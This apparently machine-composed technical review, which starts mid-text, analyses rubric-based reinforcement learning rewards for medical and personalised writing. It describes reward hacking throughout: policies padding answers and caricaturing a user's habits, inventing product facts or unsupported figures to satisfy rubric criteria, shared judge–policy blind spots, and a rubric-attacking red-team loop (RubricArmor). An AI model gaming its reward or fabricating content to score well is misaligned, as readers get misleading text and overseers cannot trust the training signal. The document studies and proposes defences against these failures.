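No doctors compared the pairs, and the panel's instructions may have widened the untrained model's lead. The panel was told to treat conciseness as one of the five qualities, pay special attention to factual correctness, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These are sensible criteria for medical answers, but they also penalise the trained policy's main weaknesses.

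A stronger training judge reduced the damage but did not remove it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even the science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the untrained model.

These results also make the medical policy's gain on HealthBench less reassuring, because that test scores answers with rubrics too. The panel reached a majority both with and without the rubric on 718 HealthBench prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answer on 407 of them.

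### Rubrics mostly list what to include

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics' content is responsible. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical prompts. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight, while absence-based criteria, which reward an answer for avoiding errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

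Weighted by points, the policy met 42.5% of presence-based criteria after training, up from 27.6%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, where the share met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The policy had learned to add warnings, but the panel's rating for safety fell slightly.

Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. For a given prompt, the versions that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect showed almost no correlation (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims. Meeting more absence-based criteria had no correlation with length.

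All of this is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't train a second policy on rubrics with more absence-based criteria, which would have tested the explanation directly. Something else in the training might have favoured long answers, which would have met more presence-based criteria because they included more material.

They also note that the effects were milder on HealthBench, where absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, and call this consistent with its more balanced rubrics. But the balance of those rubrics can't explain why the ratings fell less, because the policy never trained on them and the panel didn't see them when it gave the ratings in the table.

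Personal rubrics are likely to have the same imbalance. Four of the kitchen reviewer's five criteria reward the presence of something, and only the one about exclamation marks rewards an absence. A rubric generator can quote the short openings in forty reviews, but those reviews also leave out countless things, most of them for no particular reason.

### Why an occasional habit becomes constant

Presence-based criteria have a further problem in personalised writing, because many habits are only occasional. Suppose the kitchen reviewer makes fun of the instruction manual in 12 of the 40 reviews (30%), and the rubric gives the criterion "makes fun of the manual" weight $w$. We derived the following argument from the scoring rule, and it is not a published result.

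Let $p$ be the share of the policy's drafts that make the joke. If the joke has no effect on the other criteria, this criterion's expected contribution to the reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward from the habit}] = w\,p$$

The expected reward for jokes increases with $p$, the fraction of generated reviews that contain one, up to $p = 1$. If the reviewer jokes in 30% of reviews, a policy that matches this rate gets $0.3w$, while one that jokes in every review gets $w$. The reward doesn't depend on the reviewer's own rate, so the best policy is the same for a reviewer who jokes in 90% of reviews.

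Whenever some drafts in a group make the joke and others don't, the ones with it score $w$ higher, other things being equal, so GRPO trains the model to make the joke more often. This effect stops only when all the drafts in a group make the joke or none do.

A KL penalty keeps the rate below 100% but doesn't bring it to 30%. If the reference model makes the joke at rate $p_0$, and training maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the best rate $p^*$ satisfies

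$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{w/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model already matches the reviewer at 30%, the criterion is worth a fifth of the score ($w = 0.2$), and $\beta$ is 0.1. The rate that maximises the training objective is then 76%. Any positive weight moves a policy that started at the right rate away from it. In principle, one could choose $w$ to reach 30% from a different starting point, but that requires knowing the reference model's rate for every habit, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the effect of a given weight.

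Drafts become even less like the reviewer's own writing when the rubric rewards several occasional habits. If the reviewer has five independent habits, each in 30% of reviews, all five appear together in about one review in 400, but the policy that maximises the reward puts all five in every draft. This happens even though each criterion is true of the reviewer and each verdict is correct.

A formula from research on simulated opinion surveys can express the degree of caricature. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026), which compares simulated survey populations with real ones, scales a group's distance from the average by a factor $\gamma$:

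$$p^{(\gamma)} = \bar p + \gamma\,(p - \bar p)$$

At $\gamma = 0$ the policy writes for the group as it would for the average user, at $\gamma = 1$ it reproduces the group's difference from the average, and above 1 it exaggerates that difference. If 5% of all reviews make fun of the manual and 30% of this reviewer's do, a policy that does so in every review it writes for this reviewer has $\gamma = (1 - 0.05)/(0.30 - 0.05) = 0.95/0.25 = 3.8$.

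Exaggeration can also happen within a single draft. If the reward uses the judge's probability of answering "yes", a dry aside about the manual might score 0.7 and a whole paragraph of mockery 0.99. The paragraph scores higher because it more clearly fits the rubric, even though the reviewer might prefer the aside.

*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) comes closest to measuring caricature. A language model read ten posts by each of 50 bloggers and wrote five yes/no questions about the distinctive traits of each blogger's style. The bloggers' own posts showed 42.7% of these traits on average. Texts that another model wrote from an extracted style profile showed 54.2%, so by this measure the imitations were more typical of the bloggers' styles than their own posts were.

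A separate model trained to recognise authorship scored the profile-based texts at 0.502 for similarity to the real author, only slightly above the 0.484 for texts written with no information about the author and well below the 0.756 for the author's own posts. Sawant explains the high trait scores as circular, because one model extracts salient features to write from and another extracts salient features to check. Training a policy on an inferred rubric would introduce the same circularity.

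However, the traits were poor. Posts by other bloggers showed 39.0% of them, barely fewer than posts by the blogger they were meant to describe. When Sawant repeated the extraction for ten authors, the lists overlapped by only 0.22 on average, where 1 means identical. The study also used prompting, not reinforcement learning. It shows that imitations can outscore an author on a list of traits, but not how far they exaggerated the author's actual style.

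A test for caricature therefore has to measure how exaggerated texts are, as well as whether they are recognisable. CoMPosT, a method summarised in *Shachi* (2025), gives simulated personas two scores. The individuation score measures whether a persona differs from the default, and the exaggeration score measures how far the simulation amplifies the persona's features. A personal rubric reward resembles only the individuation score.

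### What strict filtering leaves out

PARL would not have given the policy the criterion about manuals, because at a threshold of 1.0 its filter drops any habit missing from even one text. Real reviews met almost all the criteria that PARL-A kept, so a policy that always met them would hardly exaggerate the habits they describe.

Keeping only habits that appear in all ten reviews limits the rubric to those that are nearly constant. If a reviewer shows a habit in 90% of reviews, the chance that all ten show it is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so the filter would remove it about two times out of three. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would keep more of the style, but a policy that maximised the reward could then double the frequency of some habits by showing them in every review.

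Occasional habits matter to a person's style. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) adopts a definition by the linguists Crystal and Davy that includes "occasional linguistic idiosyncrasies". Readers may remember the kitchen reviewer's jokes about manuals because they don't appear in every review.

A habit left out of the rubric can still appear in the drafts. The policy starts with the earlier model's rate, the reward doesn't directly change it, and the KL penalty helps keep it there. If the earlier model was fine-tuned on users' texts, that rate might be close to right. This is another reason to fine-tune before GRPO, because imitation can supply the occasional habits and the rubric can enforce the constant ones. The rate can still drift if the habit tends to accompany something the rubric rewards.

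### Sets of drafts, conditions and limits

A reward that scores each draft separately can't express how often a feature should appear. If a draft with a particular joke earns $a$ and one without it earns $b$, and a fraction $p$ of drafts include the joke, the average reward is $ap + b(1-p)$. This is linear in $p$, so the best rate is 0% or 100% unless $a$ and $b$ are equal.

Scoring a set of drafts removes this limit. The judge could count the jokes in $N$ reviews of different products, and the reward could fall with the squared distance between their share and 30%. If the policy writes each review without seeing the others, the best rate is

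$$p^* = \frac{0.3N - 0.5}{N-1}$$

This gives about 28% for ten reviews and about 23% for four. The rate is below 30% because a lower rate makes the count vary less from set to set. With only one review, the best policy never makes the joke.

Scoring drafts as a set would need changes to GRPO. If every draft in a group received the set's score, all their advantages would be zero, so the system would have to compare several sets or estimate what each draft contributed to its own set. The set also shouldn't be GRPO's usual group, because those drafts all review the same product. A target of jokes in 30% of them would train the policy to joke at random instead of in reviews of products that suit a joke.

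The target rate is also uncertain. If three of ten reviews contain a joke, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 11% to 60%, and if 12 of 40 do, it narrows to about 18% to 45%. Set-level criteria would therefore benefit from using the reviewer's whole history, even though PARL's generator reads only ten texts.

A conditional criterion may fit better when the habit has a cause. If the reviewer mocks manuals only when they are badly translated, "Makes fun of the manual if it is badly translated" can be right every time it applies, and the scoring formula can leave it out otherwise. But with three examples of the joke and seven without it, a rubric generator can easily find a condition that fits by accident.

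The policy writes the review, so it could also meet the condition by falsely claiming that the manual was badly translated, and then earn the points for the joke. To prevent this, the judge should look for the condition in the task's description of the product or the user's experience, not in the draft.

Penalising excess solves only part of the problem. A negative weight on "Makes more than one joke about the manual" would prevent a paragraph of mockery, but the policy could still make exactly one joke in every review. A blunt penalty can also remove too much. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), a prompt discouraged models from reusing an author's sentences and phrases. Most models then repeated less than people usually do across their own reviews, even though favourite expressions can be part of a person's style.

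### OpenAI's goblins

A rewarded habit can also appear in text written for people who never asked for it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes how its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. With GPT-5.4, the increase was large enough for OpenAI to trace the cause.

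ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses did.

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. A goblin metaphor is one way to be playful, so each score may have been reasonable on its own, but over many updates the small preference became a verbal tic.

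The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred to responses written without the instructions. It also describes a feedback loop in which some rewarded outputs became examples for later supervised fine-tuning, which made the model more likely to repeat the tic. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be tics.

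OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its programming tool.

Nerdy was a personality that any user could select, not a rubric inferred from one person's writing, and OpenAI doesn't say whether Nerdy's reward used a rubric. The evidence for transfer is also a correlation between two rates, not the result of a controlled experiment. Still, the case suggests a risk when one policy serves many users. If training rewards the kitchen reviewer's jokes about manuals, the jokes may turn up in a gardener's reviews, and checking only the kitchen reviewer's drafts would miss them.

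### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

A generated rubric can also reward something that no honest draft can provide. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested this with 169 tasks that require a conclusion the supplied documents don't support. In one, the documents reported no trials of ivermectin for preventing COVID-19 infection, but the task required a single percentage for the chance that it works. One criterion in a model-written rubric gave full marks for answering "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials meant no probability. An answer that gave this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained the documents gave no such figure scored 36.

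In the test, a model first writes a rubric from the question and documents. A second model reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as highly as possible. A judge then uses the rubric to score that answer and an honest one prepared in advance. Finally, a checking model compares the second model's answer with a certificate, which lists what the documents do and don't allow an answer to claim. The rubric fails if the second model's answer is dishonest and scores at least as high as the honest one.

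Rubrics from eleven models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. They failed on 36% to 98% of 45 harder tasks, which were chosen because at least two of three reference models had failed them. Rubrics written to follow the certificates failed on none of the 45. A rubric can therefore resist these attacks if its writer knows which claims to forbid.

Asking for such a rubric helped less than supplying that knowledge. When Qin and colleagues told three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence, the models' failure rates on the harder tasks fell from 36% to 22%, 42% to 36%, and 67% to 49%. Only the last drop was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for three comparisons.

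The exact rates are uncertain because they depend heavily on the checking model. Given the same rubrics, answers and scores, three checking models found failures on 33%, 67% and 76% of the harder tasks. The study also didn't involve training a policy, and its tasks concern evidence rather than style.

Some personal criteria cause a similar problem, however. If the prompt mentions neither a flaw nor an older toaster, an honest draft for the kitchen reviewer loses two-fifths of the score, while a draft that invents both gets full marks. The judge's verdicts are correct, since the invented draft does name a flaw and make a comparison. The mistake is applying those criteria to a task that doesn't supply the facts needed to meet them.

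### Too much personalisation

Including true facts about a user can also make a text worse. The benchmark *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) partly tests whether a model leaves out personal information when it should. Its 200 synthetic users are based on pooled and anonymised social-media activity and have invented conversations, posts and calendars. In one example of what to avoid, a hotel recommendation mentions the user's earlier interest in facial surgery.

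Where they apply, four checks count as hard failures, whatever the other merits of the response:

- It brings up a topic the user has rejected.
- It reveals private information without a clear need.
- It relies on a preference that has expired or changed.
- It announces what it knows, with a phrase such as "I know you like X".

A criterion such as "refers to the user's interests" would reward a response that mentions those interests even where they don't help with the request. "Uses the user's interests only where they help with the request" is closer to the preference, but the judge must then decide what helps.

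The benchmark also has tests that work like the conditional and set-level criteria above. In some tasks, the question has nothing to do with the user's interests, and the right response ignores them. In others, the same preference is relevant to a whole series of questions, and the model has to stop using it after a few answers because the repetition can become tiresome even when no single answer is bad.

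Jiang and colleagues tested eight combinations of models and ways of reading the user's history. Scores ranged from 74.9% to 87.3% on general questions that needed no personalisation. They ranged from 38.0% to 77.3% when the history contained a sensitive event, such as a bereavement or a job loss, that the model was not supposed to mention.

The form of the user information also mattered. When a short written profile replaced the whole history, GPT-5.5's score across three tests of restraint fell from 75.4% to 71.0%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 57.0% to 69.9%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 treats everything in a profile as safe to use, while Gemini is more likely to use sensitive events from the raw history.

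These models were not trained on personal rubrics, but the finding is relevant to what goes in a policy's prompt. A rubric is an even shorter profile, and the reward encourages the policy to use every line of it. For the kitchen reviewer, a criterion such as "mentions family life" might come from ten cheerful reviews about cooking with a partner. If the couple later separated, a draft that mentioned family life would still earn the points, even though it might be the one the reviewer least wanted to read.

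## How the reward drifts as the policy, the rubric and the user change

A rubric that rewards mentions of a partner can be accurate when the generator writes it and wrong six months later. Any rubric can go out of date in this way, even if the kitchen reviewer has confirmed every criterion. During training, the policy's drafts change, and some systems rewrite the rubric to keep up with them. Afterwards, the reviewer's taste may change, and the user history may fill with reviews that the policy helped to write. Each change would show in a different way:

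| What changes | What goes wrong | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | The rubric stops separating better drafts from worse ones, or misses new faults | Most drafts get the same high score, or readers notice faults that cost no points |
| The rubric | Scores from different training steps measure different things | The score of an unchanged draft moves |
| The user | Old criteria penalise what the user now prefers | The user's newest texts fail criteria that older ones met |
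| The user history | The rubric describes the policy | Assisted texts meet nearly every criterion, while texts the user writes alone fail some |

### When the policy outgrows a fixed rubric

Early in training, the toaster drafts received a range of scores. Later, they might all score 1.0, which gives GRPO no signal to train on, even though one draft compares two toasters in useful detail and another says only that the old one was slower.

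*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) explains the problem with a short calculation. Let $\alpha_i$ be the share of the policy's probability on response $i$ within a sampled set, and $E_i$ that response's score. The expected score is $\sum_i \alpha_i E_i$. If training moves a small amount $\varepsilon$ of probability from response $j$ to response $i$, the expected score changes by

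$$\varepsilon\,(E_i - E_j)$$

The gap between the two scores is therefore the whole incentive to prefer one response to the other.

A fixed rubric can also miss faults that appear only during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards points for saying that limewater turns milky, so an answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid still gets full marks. The kitchen policy might similarly start opening every review with "I wanted to love this toaster". The sentence has fewer than 12 words, so it passes, and nobody would have thought to forbid it before the policy began repeating it.

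### Adding criteria as faults appear

Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, looks for missing criteria at every training step:

1. The current policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. A language model, o3-mini, compares the responses in pairs. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria.
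3. The system merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge scores the policy's responses on the original and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

*EvoRubrics* (2026) describes the criteria added by Rezaei and colleagues' method as a pool that grows during training, but their published algorithm empties the list after each step, so the next step starts with no added criteria.

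They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on general and expert questions with human-written rubrics. The table shows scores on held-out questions, graded only on human-written criteria, and win rates on two public tests in which a judge model compares answers.

| Training | General questions | Expert questions | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
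| None | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous step as control | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

OnlineRubrics beat the fixed human-written rubrics on every measure. However, adjusting for length cuts its lead on AlpacaEval from 8.6 points to 2.4, so longer answers probably account for much of the lead. On the held-out questions, OnlineRubrics was barely ahead of the method in the third row, where o3-mini drew its extra criteria from single responses by the reference model. Those criteria didn't change with the policy, so much of the gain on these questions may come from having a fuller rubric.

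Some of the new criteria were absence-based, a type that Mahmoud and colleagues found was scarce in medical rubrics. One rewarded answers for avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration".

Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in the training gradient is at most $c\,\lVert w_I\rVert_1$, where $w_I$ contains the weights of the criteria missing from the rubric and $c$ depends on the policy. Adding a criterion lowers this bound only if the criterion belongs to the true set, which is doubtful for a personal rubric. A model that compares two drafts of a toaster review without knowing the reviewer will suggest criteria that match what most readers like. If the reviewer rambles on purpose, adding "avoids digressions" introduces an error.

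### Writing a new rubric for each set of drafts

In DynamicRubric, a generator with 8 billion parameters reads a set of the policy's responses and then writes the whole rubric as yes/no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. A frozen judge applies these criteria. Training alternates between two stages, both using GRPO. The first trains the generator on the current policy's responses, and the second trains the policy on the updated generator's rubrics.

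One part of the generator's reward favours criteria that split the responses:

$$R_{\text{disc}} = \frac{\sum_m w_m\,\bar v_m(1-\bar v_m)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

Here $w_m$ is the weight of criterion $m$ and $\bar v_m$ is the share of responses that meet it. Two of the four toaster drafts name a concrete flaw, so this criterion contributes the maximum of 0.25. All four avoid exclamation marks, so the exclamation-mark criterion contributes nothing.

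This measure doesn't distinguish criteria that favour better responses from those that favour worse ones, so the opposite criterion, "names no concrete flaw", would also earn 0.25. The other part of the reward applies the new criteria to separate responses to the same prompt, called anchors, which a public dataset has ranked from best to worst. The generator earns more when the better-ranked responses score higher.

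An 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way won 67.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, up from 38.5% before training. When trained on fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter generator, it won 58.5%. On WritingBench, the policy scored 57.8 before training, 61.6 with fixed rubrics and 64.3 when trained this way. The fixed-rubric generator had no comparable training and didn't see the responses, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of updating.

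A second round of training was a cleaner test. Starting from the same improved policy, training with the updated generator produced larger gains than training with the old one on all four writing and conversation benchmarks. A generator that continued training on the original policy's responses sometimes got worse. This supports the claim that criteria need to be updated as the policy changes, at least for general quality. Tencent now uses a model trained with DynamicRubric for all AI answers in WeChat Search. It reports significant gains in search volume and time spent, but doesn't give their size.

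The method would be harder to apply to one person because nobody has ranked a set of toaster reviews by the kitchen reviewer's taste. Placing a real review above imitations, as PARL does, might provide a short ranking. The trained generator reached 73.3% on Personalized RewardBench, but Ma and colleagues' best reward model had already scored between 72% and 76% on that benchmark without any information about the person asking.

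### What a changing rubric costs

Suppose the generator replaces the criterion about exclamation marks, because every draft meets it, with "gives the price paid". Draft A doesn't mention the price, so its score falls from 0.8 to 0.6 even though its text hasn't changed. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) gives a real example from a mathematics problem about a rectangle. At step 50 of training, the rubric mostly checked outcomes. By step 350 it required particular intermediate equations, and by step 700 it had separate criteria for setup, optimisation, geometric justification, final value and presentation.

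GRPO can tolerate a changing rubric because it compares only responses scored on the same rubric. But a rising average reward over training may mean better drafts or easier criteria, so it can't show when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep. Rezaei and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every checkpoint on fixed human-written rubrics that contained none of the added criteria. A changing rubric would also be a problem for Personalized GRPO, because its running averages would mix scores from different rubrics.

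Dropping a criterion that every draft meets can also be a mistake. A criterion against exclamation marks, for example, has no effect on a group of drafts that all avoid them, but it would matter again as soon as a draft included one. A fixed rubric would penalise that draft immediately, whereas a changing rubric that had dropped the criterion would do so only if the rubric generator restored it.

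### The case for freezing the rubric

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rubric for each prompt and keeps it fixed throughout training, although the paper calls its rubrics dynamic. The system therefore builds each rubric only once and judges the policy's early and late responses by the same criteria. The policy's prompt also includes the rubric, so changing the rubric would change the instructions as well as the reward.

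The rubrics are detailed enough to make ties less likely. A language model proposes 15 to 20 aspects of quality for a writing request, merges them into five to eight, and describes levels of achievement for each on a scale of 10 to 16 points. Training skips any group whose drafts still tie, as IAP's does, but skipping a group doesn't identify the remaining differences between its drafts.

The 4-billion-parameter version scored 0.863 on WritingBench, compared with 0.681 for its base model. In their training comparisons, Zhao and colleagues tested ways to build the rubric and what reinforcement learning adds to fine-tuning, so the results don't show that a frozen rubric beats an evolving one.

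Another reason to keep personal rubrics fixed is that the user can then check them. The kitchen reviewer can approve five criteria once, but can't review eight new ones at every training step. *EvoRubric* (2026) describes a possible compromise, which keeps base criteria fixed while adding new criteria to a separate pool and removing those that every response meets. The approved criteria could form the base and have most of the weight, and temporary ones could catch problems such as the repeated opening.

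### When the user's taste changes

Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, measured how much people's writing changes over time. They took abstracts by 100 researchers and reviews by 100 Amazon reviewers, all with long histories, and divided each person's writing into five consecutive periods. A person's reviews from the first and last periods differed 2.2 to 4.3 times as much as random samples of that person's reviews, depending on the measure. The ratio was largest for style, measured by the use of function words such as "the" and "but". For abstracts, the ratios ranged from 1.9 to 7.1.

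Kim and Kim caution that a change over time isn't always a change in preference. A reviewer who moves from toasters to novels will use different words even if their preferences stay the same.

#### How much weight old texts deserve

*LATTE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of weighting a reviewer's old reviews. It compressed each reviewer's history into a vector that guided a frozen model with 8 billion parameters, and scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Without a history, the model scored 0.176. An average of all past reviews raised this to 0.219, an average of the last eight to 0.223, and an average that gave older reviews less weight to 0.231. The choice of weighting changed the score by at most 0.012, much less than the 0.043 gained by adding the plain average of all reviews.

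Li and colleagues' own method forecast the reviewer's next position from the sequence of past ones and subtracted what similar people had written about the same products. It scored 0.259. A plain average with the same subtraction scored 0.240, so about half of the method's gain over a plain average without it came from the subtraction.

They also explain when old texts help. Suppose a user's style moves by a fixed amount $g$ with each text, and each text adds random noise with total variance $V$. To predict text number $T$, the average of all earlier texts has an expected squared error of

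$$\frac{T^2}{4}\,g^2 + \frac{V}{T-1}$$

while the latest text alone has an error of $g^2 + V$. The average is less noisy but lags behind. Setting the two errors equal shows that the average is better only if $g^2/V < 4/((T-1)(T+2))$. With ten past reviews, this allows a drift per review of up to about 18% of the noise's standard deviation. With forty, the limit is about 5%. A longer history therefore needs fading weights more, because its oldest texts are further out of date.

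PARL's filter handles changing habits badly. Suppose the kitchen reviewer used short openings until three reviews ago and now starts with a story. Seven of the ten latest reviews show the old habit and three show the new one, so a threshold of 1.0 removes both criteria, and a threshold of 0.5 keeps the old one and rejects the new one. If a review's weight halved with every three newer reviews, the new habit would get about 56% of the weight, so the 0.5 threshold would keep it and reject the old one. The right rate of fading is uncertain because Li and colleagues tested vectors rather than rubrics.

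Results from fine-tuning are also mixed. In Kim and Kim's experiments, adapters trained on researchers' accumulated abstracts scored 0.319 on ROUGE-1 in the first test period and 0.282 in the fourth. Adapters updated only with each new period's abstracts stayed between 0.316 and 0.321. The two approaches did about equally well on reviews. Old texts may not be the only cause of the decline, because training on a random 30% of each new batch of abstracts also beat training on all of it.

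#### Lasting changes and different occasions

A user's texts may contradict each other because they were written for different occasions, not because the user's taste changed. The kitchen reviewer may write briefly about a toaster that works and at length about one that caught fire. If the long reviews are spread across the years, the rubric needs a condition, such as asking for more detail when a product fails. If they are all recent, the rubric may need updating.

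The relevance of a user's past texts can matter as much as their date. Kim and Kim retrieved past texts only when they closely matched the new request, which was the case for 41% of requests, and this raised the ROUGE-1 score of the generated reviews from 0.319 to 0.326.

Some systems separate lasting preferences from recent ones. *Temporal User Profiling with LLMs* (2025), a paper on recommendation, has a model read the same history twice and write a short-term and a long-term profile. *To Memories and Beyond* (2026) attaches dated evidence to every item in a profile and gives more weight to stable habits than to one-off mentions. A rubric could do the same by storing the dates of the texts that support each criterion.

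But putting dated evidence in the policy's prompt may not be enough. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) found that models were generally better at recalling how a user's preferences had changed than at applying the latest ones. Resolving the conflict in the rubric would therefore be safer than leaving it to the policy.

Needs can also change within a single conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains models for emotional support, where someone may first want reassurance and later advice. A frozen generator writes a new rubric at each turn, and all the responses in a GRPO group are scored against it. When this reward replaced that of an existing method, the score on one test of empathy rose from 28.1 to 81.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but only from 25.4 to 36.7 with GPT-5.5. The comparison replaced the entire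 reward, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from changing the rubric between turns. The design suits a user whose taste varies by occasion, because the criteria change with the situation while the rule for choosing them stays fixed.

### When the history fills with the policy's own text

The next risk arises after the user starts posting the policy's drafts. The following loop is a conjecture based on how these systems work, not an experimental finding:

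1. The generator infers a rubric from reviews that the kitchen reviewer wrote alone.
2. The policy trains on that rubric and drafts a new review. The draft contains the rewarded habits and some habits of the policy's own.
3. The reviewer changes a few words, or none, and posts it.
4. The system adds the posted review to the user history as the reviewer's writing.
5. The generator infers a new rubric from the latest texts, which now include the policy's habits.
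6. Training on the new rubric reinforces those habits, and later drafts show them more consistently.

The policy's scores would stay high throughout, because the criteria increasingly describe what it already does.

A strict filter, which keeps a criterion only if all ten texts the generator reads meet it, could speed up the loop. If a habit appears in 90% of the reviewer's own texts and the policy always includes it, the habit has a 35% chance of passing when the reviewer wrote all ten texts, 59% when the policy wrote five of them, and 100% when the policy wrote all ten. Omissions spread even faster, because a single policy-written review without a short opening removes that criterion, even if the reviewer has always written short openings.

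Favouring recent texts makes this contamination worse. If the last ten of a reviewer's fifty reviews were assisted, a generator given only the ten latest texts gets none that the reviewer wrote alone, while one given the full history gets forty. To follow changes in taste without learning from its own output, a system must record which texts the reviewer wrote unaided, and the reviewer must keep writing some.

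Assisted texts are still useful. Posting a draft unchanged is weak evidence that the reviewer found it acceptable, and edits are more informative. If the reviewer deletes the joke about the manual from three drafts in a row, the system should learn from the deletions. To do that, it must store the original drafts as well as the posted versions.

Kim and Kim warn that repeatedly optimising for a user's current viewpoint may create an echo chamber, though they don't measure this effect. They recommend letting users edit or reset their preferences. In OpenAI's goblin case, model outputs returned as training data, but through the company's fine-tuning set rather than one user's history.

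### Shared blind spots

The policy and its evaluator can also adapt to each other. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues hypothesise that this often leads both to converge on the same blind spots instead of removing them. Shan and Shao similarly list feedback loops, drifting criteria and dependence on the evaluator as risks of updating a rubric and a policy together.

A judge trained on drafts that users have posted can reinforce its own errors. Suppose the policy writes that a toaster "has its quirks", the judge wrongly counts this as a concrete flaw, and the user posts the draft in a hurry. Training on that draft as a success makes the judge more confident that the phrase names a flaw. The policy then uses the phrase more often, which increases its agreement with the judge without correcting the error.

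DynamicRubric and EvoRubric avoid this loop by freezing the judge, but the generator can still adapt to the judge's errors. DynamicRubric rewards criteria that split the responses, and this reward is highest when half of them pass, whatever the reason. If the judge were guessing whether each response "sounds sincere", that criterion would contribute about 0.22 on average in a group of eight responses, close to the maximum of 0.25. The anchors should discourage such criteria because random verdicts don't favour better responses. In one test, removing the anchors lowered the generator's average accuracy only from 58.1% to 56.9%, but the effect could build up over many rounds.

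Blind spots can also exist from the start when the policy, generator and judge are copies of one model, an option the DynamicRubric paper presents as an advantage. If that model can't distinguish a real comparison from a vague one, the generator is unlikely to write a criterion that separates them, and the judge couldn't apply such a criterion reliably.

In DynamicRubric's second round, the policy kept improving on outside benchmarks, which is mild evidence against rapid convergence. However, two rounds are too few to rule out slower convergence, and the anchors gave the generator a standard that didn't come from the policy. The closest equivalent for a personal rubric is text the user wrote without help, which becomes scarcer as the user relies more on the policy.

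## Detecting and reducing exploitation of the reward

A policy's training score can rise because its toaster reviews are getting better, because the judge credits them for criteria they don't meet, or because they exaggerate the reviewer's habits. The score alone doesn't show which. Developers can repair the rubric before training, make the reward harder to exploit and monitor other signals during training, and test the finished policy on things the reward didn't cover.

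These measures address different failures. A stronger judge will detect when a draft only appears to compare two toasters, but it can't add a criterion missing from the rubric. Researchers have tested the methods below mostly on medicine, science, general instructions and questions about images, so applying them to one person's rubric is an extrapolation.

### Attacking the rubric before training

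Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rubric Armor* a way to find a rubric's gaps before a policy does. Their system, RubricArmor, repeats four steps:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and names the defect.
2. The judge scores the answer. The attack counts only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which sees neither the criteria nor the score, checks that the defect is real and serious.
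4. A repair model rewrites the rubric. The system accepts the new version only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model confirms that the other valid criteria are intact.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change. For the kitchen reviewer, an attacker might submit a toaster review that complains about the box and compares the toaster with an old kettle. This review could pass all five criteria without mentioning toast. A repair might change the criterion "compares with a product owned before" to "compares with an older product of the same kind".

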